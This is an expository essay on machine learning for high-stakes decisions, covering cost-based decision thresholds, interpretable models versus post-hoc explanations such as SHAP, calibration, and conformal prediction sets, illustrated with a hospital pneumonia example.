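# Accuracy, interpretability and uncertainty in machine learning models used for decisions

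## How a prediction becomes a decision

Machine learning programs find patterns in recorded data and apply them to new cases, without a programmer writing the rules by hand. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse, banks to estimate which borrowers will default, and courts in the United States to estimate which defendants will be arrested again. The people who act on these estimates generally want accuracy, interpretability and a reliable statement of uncertainty. Accuracy means that predictions come close, on average, to what happens in new cases. Interpretability means that a person can follow how the program gets from the facts of a case to its prediction. A reliable statement of uncertainty lets people judge how much to trust each prediction. If a program gives many cases a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them should come true, which statisticians call calibration.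 Many researchers believe that getting more of one of these qualities means giving up some of another. Others think the conflict is mostly a myth, and who is right depends partly on what people do with the predictions.

### Models, loss and unseen data

A supervised model is a function that takes in facts about a case, called inputs, and returns a prediction of some outcome. In a hospital, the inputs might be a patient's age, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and the outcome might be whether the patient deteriorated within a week. The model comes from training data, which consists of past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes. Training is the search for values of the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, that give the lowest average loss over those cases. The loss measures how bad a single prediction was, given the actual outcome.

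The obvious loss, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, works poorly for training because training usually makes small adjustments, and most small adjustments don't change the number of mistakes. *Machine Learning*, a chapter for physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), starts instead from the squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the outcome is 1 when a patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise, a prediction of 0.9 for a patient who deteriorates has a loss of 0.01, and a prediction of 0.3 has a loss of 0.49. The function with the lowest expected squared loss returns the true probability of the outcome for each set of inputs. Training therefore pushes a model towards these probabilities, although with limited data its predictions may still be far from them.

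A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model predicts well. A program that stored every past patient would make no mistakes about them but could predict nothing about a new one. Modellers call milder forms of this failure overfitting, and they guard against it by holding back some cases, the test data, until training is over. Duarte and colleagues add that modellers should not use the test data to choose between versions of the model, because the test would then no longer be independent. A separate validation set serves that purpose. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz use "accuracy" to mean the average loss on data the model had no access to during training.

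Papers often report two more specific measures. The share correct is the proportion of cases in which the predicted answer matches the true one, which is all that "accuracy" means in many papers. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of deteriorating patients that the model correctly flags against the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging a patient changes.

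### From a probability to an action

A model can predict a label, such as "this patient will deteriorate", or a probability, such as "this patient has a 30 per cent chance of deteriorating". Neither is an action, such as giving the patient a bed. Software makes it easy to confuse these. The Python library scikit-learn turns probabilities into labels at a cut-off of 0.5 unless the user changes it, and its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

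For example, a hospital must decide whether to admit each pneumonia patient or send the patient home. The numbers here are invented. Sending home a patient who then deteriorates (a miss) has a loss of 4 units, and admitting a patient who would have recovered at home (a false alarm) has a loss of 1. Correct decisions have a loss of 0 by convention, even though a correctly admitted patient still occupies a bed. The 4 and the 1 therefore measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same patient.

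Let p be the probability that the patient deteriorates if sent home. The expected cost of an action is the cost of each possible result, weighted by its probability. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of 4 × p. Admitting has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Admission is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ 4p, which rearranges to p ≥ 1/5. In general:

decision threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

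At p = 0.3, sending the patient home has an expected cost of 1.2, and admitting them has an expected cost of 0.7. The hospital should therefore admit the patient, even though they will probably recover. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be best to act as if one thing were true when another is more probable, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only when the two errors cost the same. In scikit-learn's credit example, lending to a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so the lender should refuse when the chance of default is above one in six.

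In practice, people set decision thresholds by debating the consequences of errors. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The estimate helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual recommendation is a threshold of 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. Much of that disagreement concerns how bad each error is, so more patient data would not settle it.

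Probabilities also help the hospital choose among more than two actions. Suppose it can ask a senior doctor to review a case, at a loss of 0.4 units, and suppose (generously) that the review always reaches the right answer. Review is then better than sending the patient home when 4p exceeds 0.4, and better than admission when 1 − p exceeds 0.4. So the hospital should refer every case with p between 0.1 and 0.6 to the senior doctor, a range it could not work out from labels alone. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise treats abstention as one more action with its own value.

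### Equally often right, unequally costly

Imagine that 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 would deteriorate at home. Two models sort them, and two crude policies serve for comparison. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | Misses | False alarms | Share correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 90% | 340 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 90% | 160 |
| Send everyone home | 100 | 0 | 90% | 400 |
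| Admit everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

Models A and B make 100 mistakes each, but most of A's are the more serious kind, and in total they do more than twice as much harm as B's. Sending everyone home, which requires no model, is also right 90 per cent of the time. Always predicting that an outcome won't happen is highly accurate whenever the outcome is rare.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that if the two error costs are scaled to add up to 1, accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct) equals 1 minus twice the expected cost in the special case where each error costs one half. Ranking models by accuracy therefore amounts to assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal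 systems accept. The practice is nevertheless common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most frequent measure at two of them, ICML (a general machine learning conference) and FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability).

The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so it avoids this problem, but it reflects only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUC at 0.91, yet even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Two models with the same AUC can also perform differently at the cut-off someone actually uses. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two ROC curves with the same area. If false alarms are acceptable in at most 10 per cent of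 negative cases, the first model detects 80 per cent of positive cases and the second only 50 per cent. Van Calster and colleagues still defend the AUC, reasonably, as a measure of how well a model separates the two groups, but they object to using it to judge whether a model is useful, because no AUC is high enough to guarantee that a model is worth using.

Expected cost reflects how useful a model is, but someone has to specify the costs. When nobody can do so precisely, Flores and colleagues propose averaging over only the plausible range, which for ADNEX might mean thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent.

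### When the past is a poor guide

All these measures are calculated from past cases, and they apply to new cases only if the new cases are similar. The simplest difference is in how common the outcome is. Suppose the hospital's model comes from a place where 10 per cent of pneumonia patients deteriorate, and a referral centre where 30 per cent deteriorate starts to use it. Suppose also that patients who deteriorate look the same in both places, as do patients who recover. Elkan derived the correction for this case. It raises a predicted probability of 0.15 to about 0.4 at the referral centre. Without it, the centre would send home a patient whose risk is well above the threshold.

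That error is easy to correct if one knows the new rate. Duarte and colleagues describe how modellers often introduce the same error themselves by training on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which makes the resulting probabilities wrong wherever the true proportions differ. No such correction works if the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that even small natural variations in the data can significantly degrade the best current models.

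A subtler problem arises when treatment affects the outcomes a model learns from. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard example, a project to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at low risk could be treated at home. The algorithm assigned low risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, but acting on it could have killed people. Asthmatic patients had done well because doctors knew the danger and gave them intensive care. The conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that they probably also reached care sooner because they were more alert to trouble with their breathing. Testing the model on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, since the patients in that data would have received the same care.

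Such a model estimates risk "under current care", in the phrase of van Geloven and colleagues, whereas the hospital's rule needs the risk if the patient goes home. Adding treatment to the inputs does not by itself provide that estimate. One example comes from a New Zealand model for heart disease, built from the records of more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts an 11 per cent risk over five years. If the entry is changed to "no medication", the figure drops to 8 per cent. It would be foolish to stop her tablets on that basis, because the most likely explanation is that earlier high blood pressure both led doctors to prescribe them and raised the risk. Estimating what would happen under a different treatment requires a randomised trial, or methods of causal inference that rely on assumptions the data alone cannot confirm.

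### High stakes and real trade-offs

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does severe harm, is hard to undo, and falls on someone who had little say in the matter. Discharging a pneumonia patient qualifies, as do many refusals of a social benefit, but recommending a film does not. The expected-cost rule does not account for who bears the harm. It adds the 4 units to the 1 as if both fell on the same person, but the patient suffers from a miss, while the hospital bears most of the cost of a false alarm. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists "who bears the consequences of each kind of error?" among the questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool.

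The wish for interpretability is also strongest when the stakes are high. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of the methods they tested produced rules that people could read. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but nobody could read them in that way, and the team judged them too risky for real patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) drew the lesson that one often has to choose between accuracy and intelligibility.

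Whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends partly on what counts as a trade-off. Grote and Buchholz say that a trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be fully met and a hard choice between them, in which each option is better than the other in some respect. They think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fails the second condition. Its predictions are hypotheses for biologists to check by experiment, and the more accurate model is clearly better for that purpose.

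Suppose the hospital's Model B is a scorecard a doctor can read, and the alternative is a black box, a model too complex for anyone to follow. If both cost 160 units per 1,000 patients, the hospital can take the scorecard and give up nothing. Now suppose the black box costs 150. The first condition holds only if no readable model could also reach 150, and that depends on all the models that might have been built, not just the two being compared. The second depends on whether being able to read the scorecard, and perhaps to spot another rule like the asthma one before it hurts anyone, could be worth 10 units.

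## What makes a model interpretable, and what an explanation tells you

People call a model interpretable in two situations. In the first, the model is short enough to read, like a scorecard that a doctor can check against a patient's chart. In the second, nobody can read the model, but a separate program produces an account of each prediction afterwards, such as "high risk, mainly because of low blood oxygen". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the readable model transparent and the later account a post-hoc interpretation. He adds that humans are interpretable only post hoc. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can inspect the brain process that produced it, and the reasons may have little to do with that process. Grote and Buchholz see an emerging consensus that interpretability depends on the model's own properties, so the later account is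 usually called an "explanation".

### Three models a doctor could read

A scorecard gives whole-number points for features of a case and adds them up. This one, with invented numbers, estimates the risk that a pneumonia patient will deteriorate at home:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 1 |
| Breathing rate of 30 or more a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen below 92% | 2 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
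|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 38% | 56% |

With the hospital's decision threshold of 20 per cent, anyone with 3 points or more gets a bed. A 70-year-old who takes 32 breaths a minute and has normal blood oxygen has exactly 3. The doctor can do the sum in her head and see that the same patient at 60 would have gone home. Some lenders use similar models. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. But borrowers can game the factors they know about. For example, asking for a higher credit limit can improve a borrower's score without making them any more likely to repay.

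A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question:

- Is blood oxygen below 92 per cent?
  - If yes, is the breathing rate 30 or more? The risk is 45 per cent if so and 25 per cent if not.
  - If no, is the patient 80 or over? The risk is 15 per cent if so and 4 per cent if not.

The training algorithm builds such a tree by trying every possible split of every input, keeping the one that reduces the error most, and repeating the search within each resulting group. This tree uses age only for patients with normal oxygen, whereas the scorecard gives everyone over 65 the same point. A reader can also see that, at a threshold of 20 per cent, only the first question affects who gets a bed.

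A generalized additive model replaces the scorecard's fixed points with curves:

score = α + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + f₃(blood oxygen)

The algorithm usually fits one curve while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, repeating until the curves stop changing. Suppose the baseline α is −2.0, and a patient's age adds 0.8, her breathing rate adds 0.5 and her good oxygen level subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.0, which the logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^1.0) converts into a risk of 27 per cent. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains that such a model stays readable even when its curves bend, because changing one input has the same effect on the score whatever the other inputs are. A doctor can therefore study one graph at a time. Caruana, Koch and colleagues used models of this type on the pneumonia data, and could remove the misleading pattern because asthma had its own term.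 *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and trees, then trying generalized additive models before moving gradually to anything more complex.

### What readability consists of

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand a model. Understanding the whole model means being able to work through every calculation, from the inputs and parameters, in a reasonable time, as with the scorecard. Understanding its parts means that each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning. A generalized additive model with 40 inputs could meet that standard even though nobody can keep 40 graphs in mind. Understanding the training algorithm means being able to prove how training will behave, for example that it will always arrive at a single best answer. Such proofs, which are more useful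 to a modeller than to a doctor, exist for linear models but not for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image and language systems.

No type of model is automatically easy to understand. A tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) mentions two standard ways to limit a model's size, which are pruning trees and using LASSO, which shrinks many of a linear model's weights to zero. How easy a model is to understand also depends on its inputs. Linear models often match neural networks only after modellers have replaced the raw measurements with elaborate constructed inputs, and a weight explains very little if nobody recognises the input it applies to.

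Räz finds that people grasp linear models and trees in different ways. In a linear model, an extra year of age adds the same amount to the prediction at 30 as at 80, so someone who knows how the model behaves for one patient knows how it behaves for all. In a tree, a reader can't infer the prediction for one group from the prediction for another, and has to start from how the tree's questions divide the patients. No simple mathematical property explains why both are readable, because small trees are not generally linear or even continuous. Räz identifies four things that make any model harder to grasp: more inputs, greater size, more complicated curves, and more interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Because a model can do well on one of these and badly on another, he doubts that a single scale of interpretability is possible.

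*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model more practically, as one whose form is usually constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. For instance, a hospital might require that predicted risk never falls as blood oxygen gets worse. A large model could obey that rule and still be mostly unreadable, so Rudin describes a spectrum from lightly constrained models to fully transparent ones. She also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, which would include the scorecard above if the company selling it refused to disclose it.

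Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, which makes data-entry errors likely. Rudin points out that if 1 per cent of entries are wrong, more than half of the completed forms will contain an error. With three inputs, about 3 per cent of forms would.

A model can be easy to read and still mislead its readers about patients. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune problems. Someone who followed the arithmetic perfectly could still conclude that vaccines cause flu. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a simulation in which an outcome depended on age and body mass index, and the researchers made the relationship steadily less linear. The linear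 model became less accurate and also a worse guide to the relationships in the data. The paper concludes that a model made of many trees can be more interpretable than a linear one, even when both are equally accurate. This seems to count against linear models more than against readable models in general, since a generalized additive model is readable and can also fit curves.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

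Many popular explanation methods are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. A gradient explanation gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, such as how quickly a patient's predicted risk would change if their breathing rate rose very slightly. For images, the same calculation produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the output most. Rudin shows two of these maps for a photograph of a dog, and they look almost the same even though one is meant to explain why the animal might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute.

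A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have led to a different decision, such as "with blood oxygen of 93 per cent instead of 91, this patient would have gone home". SHAP takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction and assigns a share of it to each input, using a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

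A small example shows how SHAP works. Model C has two yes-or-no inputs, low blood oxygen and fast breathing. It predicts a risk of 4 per cent for patients with neither, 24 per cent for low oxygen alone, 12 per cent for fast breathing alone and 56 per cent for both. Suppose that half of all patients have low oxygen and half breathe fast, independently of each other. For a patient with both, the calculation uses four averages:

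- With neither input known, the average prediction is (4 + 24 + 12 + 56) / 4 = 24.
- With only low oxygen known, it is (24 + 56) / 2 = 40.
- With only fast breathing known, it is (12 + 56) / 2 = 34.
- With both known, it is 56.

Learning about the low oxygen first raises the figure by 16 points, from 24 to 40. Learning about it after the fast breathing raises the figure by 22 points, from 34 to 56. SHAP averages the increases over the possible orders, so low oxygen gets (16 + 22) / 2 = 19 points. By the same method, fast breathing gets (10 + 16) / 2 = 13. These add up to 32, the gap between this patient's 56 per cent and the average of 24.

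It would be natural to conclude that both findings raise the risk and that oxygen matters more. But another model, D, gives this patient the same prediction and the same SHAP values:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 4% | 16% |
| Low oxygen only | 24% | 18% |
| Fast breathing only | 12% | 6% |
| Both | 56% | 56% |
| SHAP value of low oxygen, for a patient with both | 19 | 19 |
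| SHAP value of fast breathing, for a patient with both | 13 | 13 |

In Model D, fast breathing lowers the risk for patients with normal oxygen. The two models also differ for patients with low oxygen alone, whom the hospital would admit under Model C and send home under Model D.

Rudin makes a broader complaint, that explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Her argument works well against simplified copies of a black box. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and, in Rudin's account, wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a program that used only those could have produced similar scores. But her argument doesn't hold for all explanations. The SHAP values of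 19 and 13 are exactly right about what they measure, though they leave many questions about the model unanswered.

### How much an explanation rules out

A person who knows that the model has only these two inputs, and how common each finding is, can use the SHAP values in the example to rule out most combinations of the three unseen predictions. The risk for low oxygen alone must be 12 points higher than the risk for fast breathing alone, and the three predictions must add up to 40.

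Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into a general test. They represent what the recipient already knows as a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. Once she sees the prediction for a patient, she can discard every function that predicts something else for that patient. The functions that remain form the prediction class. Once she sees the explanation, she can also discard every function that would have received a different explanation, which leaves the explanation class.

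Now draw a random sample S of other patients, and consider all the patterns of predictions that each class could produce for them. The explanation is informative, for samples of that size, if

Pr(patterns from the explanation class ⊊ patterns from the prediction class) > 0

where the probability is over the choice of S, and ⊊ means that every pattern on the left also appears on the right but not the reverse. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before. A method is informative for a class of functions if its explanations pass this test for every function in the class and almost every patient, once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if they fail at every sample size.

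It would be simpler to ask whether the explanation rules out any function at all, but almost every explanation does. A tree's predictions are flat between its splits, so its gradient is zero for almost every patient. Seeing a zero rules out only trees that split at exactly this patient's measurements, and other trees can make the same predictions for any random sample. The test is otherwise easy to pass, since an explanation that restricts predictions only for patients very similar to this one is still informative. Even so, common methods fail when the class of functions is broad:

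| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope | Functions with limits on both slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth, and additive models built from them | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the nearest | Trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions, differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
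| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | | All of the functions in the row above |

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is so informative because every case closer to the patient must get the same decision as she does. Practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

The proof for SHAP and deep trees relies on how SHAP mixes the patient's own measurements with other people's. Her SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for real or imaginary people who share at least one exact measurement with her. If measurements are continuous, randomly chosen new patients almost never do. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore draw a box around each new patient, small enough to exclude everyone who shares a measurement with the original patient, and make any prediction inside it. This shifts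 the average prediction, so the tree changes its prediction in one more box elsewhere to restore the average. The original patient's prediction and SHAP values stay the same, whatever the tree predicts for the new patients. The same method works for any finite number of explained patients, so explaining more of them does not narrow the possible predictions for new patients.

SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K end points. The limit may not help much in practice, because a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million end points and the proof relies on a sample large enough to use them all. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

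### Can explanations make accuracy free?

Post-hoc explanations are attractive largely because, as Lipton puts it, they let people interpret opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance". A hospital could use the most accurate model available and add explanations later. But the theorems imply that if a doctor knows only that the model is some decision tree, a SHAP explanation does not let her infer anything with certainty about how it treats other patients. She needs some assurance that the model is simple, and the hospital may lose accuracy if it has to choose a simpler model to give her that assurance.

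But "simple" here is a much looser requirement than "readable", since a function with limited curvature can still have thousands of inputs. How informative an explanation is also depends on what the recipient knows about the model, so the owner of an existing model could in principle prove a limit on its complexity and disclose it without changing the model's predictions. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee about how fast it can change within a stated distance of the patient. The theorems do not establish whether the most accurate models satisfy limits tight enough to be useful. They also do not show that readable models are less accurate, and Rudin denies that this is generally true.

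The negative results also concern what an explanation can establish with certainty. Trees of unlimited depth include bizarre functions that training on hospital records would be very unlikely to produce. A doctor who considers those functions improbable could reasonably treat a SHAP value as evidence, though not proof. Günther and colleagues leave the question of probability to future work, and they accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs. Their theorems cover local explanations for tabular data, so they don't apply directly to image models or to the reasons a language model writes for its answers. The theorems also don't show whether people make better decisions with explanations, which requires experiments.

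### Interpretability as a means to an end

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. She argues that the word lacks a precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property captures it. She also argues that people often want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, which they can pursue in other ways. In her view, treating the lack of interpretability as the problem confuses one possible solution with the problem itself. Without anyone having to interpret the model, for example, a hospital could look for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups of patients, and could justify using the model by running a randomised trial.

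Räz has a good answer to the complaint about the meaning of interpretability, which he compares to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, people understand a decision tree and a generalized additive model in different ways, but we can state clearly what they understand about each.

Krishnan's point about ends is harder to answer. Räz replies that people can't challenge a model's predictions unless they know what those predictions are. That is true, but they might learn enough by running test cases through a black box. Lipton's observation that people ask for interpretability when they have aims that they "struggle to model formally" suggests a better reply. People can test for discrimination because someone has already thought of it and decided how to measure it. Nobody had planned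 a test for the asthma pattern, and researchers found it because they could read the model's rules. A randomised trial might also have exposed the pattern, but it would have had to send asthmatic patients home to do so.

Reading a model is still an unreliable safeguard. Doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous, but the researchers could easily have missed an equally misleading rule about a less familiar condition. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest where people can state their concerns and test for them directly. Interpretability is harder to replace when nobody has thought to test for a fault, provided that someone who reads the model knows enough to recognise it.

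## What it means to quantify a model's uncertainty

A pneumonia patient either deteriorates or recovers, so her outcome alone cannot show whether a predicted 30 per cent risk of deterioration was right. Calibration tests compare such predictions with how often the outcome occurs across many patients. Prediction sets replace the single probability with a list or range of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how much the predicted probability depends on randomness in training and on gaps in the data.

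### Comparing probabilities with frequencies

Let f(X) be the probability that a model gives a patient with inputs X, and let Y be 1 if she deteriorates and 0 if she doesn't. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it gives,

Pr(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v

In words, 30 per cent of the patients with a prediction of 30 per cent deteriorate, and the same goes for every other figure. Few patients in a test set have exactly the same prediction, so modellers group similar predictions into bins. Here are 1,000 test patients, with invented numbers:

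| Prediction | Patients | Average prediction | Share who deteriorated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 600 | 4% | 3% | 1 |
| 10–20% | 200 | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| 20–40% | 100 | 28% | 20% | 8 |
| 40–60% | 60 | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| 60–100% | 40 | 75% | 52.5% | 22.5 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share who deteriorated on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. These all lie below it, because the model overstates the risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

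ECE = (600 × 1 + 200 × 4 + 100 × 8 + 60 × 15 + 40 × 22.5) / 1,000 = 4 points

Four points sounds small, but for the 40 patients at highest risk the gap is more than five times as large.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to patients. Suppose half the patients are certain to recover, the other half are certain to deteriorate, and a model gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of recovery. That model is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions shift to 49.9 per cent for the first half and 50.1 per cent for the second, the ECE is 0 with an odd number of equal bins, because everyone falls in the middle bin, but about 50 points with an even number, because the two halves fall in different bins.

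More data does not fully solve this problem. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that test data can establish a useful upper limit on the calibration error for fixed bins, whatever the population. They also prove that no method can do this for the unbinned error when predictions vary continuously. A reported ECE therefore depends on the bins as well as the model. Gopalan and Hu prefer measures such as the smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly.

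Miscalibration is often easier to repair than to measure. The simplest repair replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of the event in its bin, so a prediction of 75 per cent becomes 52.5 per cent if the event occurred in 52.5 per cent of the bin's cases. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve that maps old predictions to new ones. A logistic correction fits only two parameters, so it needs less data but cannot fix irregular errors. All three methods change only the model's output, so they work for a scorecard as well as a neural network.

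### What 70 per cent does not promise

Suppose a calibrated model gives 200 patients a 70 per cent chance of deteriorating, and 140 of them do. Of the 100 who have kidney disease, 90 deteriorate, and of the 100 who don't, 50 deteriorate. The 70 per cent figure is accurate for the whole group, but too low for patients with kidney disease and too high for the rest. A patient with kidney disease who hears it learns how often everyone with that prediction deteriorates, not how often those with kidney disease do.

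Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event. Gopalan and Hu point out that one might give a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and another 30 per cent, without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. Calibration therefore does not identify one true probability for a particular day or patient.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 10 per cent of patients deteriorate, a model that gives every patient a 10 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide who gets a bed. Simeone uses a similar example to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

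Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many chosen groups. Checking for it would have revealed the problem with kidney disease if patients with that condition had been one of the chosen groups. But it cannot determine which patients count as "people like her". Every patient belongs to many groups, defined by age, history, medication and so on, and most combinations of these traits include too few patients to measure how often the outcome occurs.

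### Building a prediction set

Some predictions are quantities, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. A hospital might want a range for each patient and be willing to let 10 per cent of the ranges miss. Split conformal prediction can produce such ranges from any model:

1. Train the model on some of the records, and set aside 99 other patients.
2. For each of the 99, calculate a score that is higher the worse the prediction was. Here the score is the difference, in days, between the predicted and the actual stay.
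3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 3 days.
4. For a new patient, include every length of stay that would have a score no higher than the cut-off. If the model predicts 6 days, the range is 3 to 9 days.

In general, the cut-off's position is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of patients set aside. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The added 1 counts the new patient. If she is no different in kind from the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains her true stay whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. With eight or fewer patients set aside, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of patients, so the range has to include every possible stay.

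The method works for categories too. If the model gives probabilities to several possible causes of breathlessness, the score can be the negative of the probability it gave to the true cause. Suppose the cut-off is −0.15, which means that in 90 of the 99 cases the true cause got at least 15 per cent. The prediction set for a new patient includes every cause with at least 15 per cent. If the model gives 60 per cent to bacterial pneumonia, 25 per cent to viral pneumonia and 10 per cent to heart failure, the set contains both types of pneumonia, but if it gives 92 per cent to bacterial pneumonia, the set contains only that cause.

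This argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model has larger errors, so its cut-off is higher and its ranges are wider and less informative, but they contain the true outcome just as often. The choice of score also affects how informative the ranges are. The simple score above gives every patient a range of the same width, whereas dividing each error by an estimate of how unpredictable such patients are gives wider ranges to the less predictable ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

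### What the guarantee covers

For a new patient with inputs X and outcome Y, and a prediction set C(X), the guarantee is

Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a paper on planning radiotherapy, describes the probability that a range contains the true value as "at least, and almost exactly" the chosen level. The guarantee assumes only that the patients set aside for calibration and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Random draws from one population meet this assumption. If a referral centre treats sicker patients than an ordinary hospital, however, the two groups are not exchangeable, and ranges calibrated at the hospital could miss the true value much more often at the centre.

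Even when the assumption holds, the 90 per cent is an average over possible groups of 99 patients as well as over new patients. A hospital that calibrates once uses only one such group, so its coverage may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage, which for 99 patients has a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of about 3 points. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the effect of group size on images of colon tissue. With only 10 images for calibration, 19 per cent of calibrations gave coverage below 85 per cent. This is close to the theoretical figure. With 10 scores the cut-off is the largest of them, so coverage falls below 85 per cent when all 10 come from the lowest 85 per cent of scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰,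 or about 20 per cent. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images. Collecting a few hundred cases is fairly easy for a common illness but can be very difficult for a rare one.

It is harder to overcome the fact that the guarantee is an average over patients. Coverage can be 90 per cent overall when it is 95 per cent for four fifths of patients and 70 per cent for the rest. If the hospital knows which group it is concerned about, it can calibrate that group separately, with its own sorted list and cut-off, and the guarantee then holds within the group. Each group needs enough patients for this, so it works for a handful of groups but not for hundreds.

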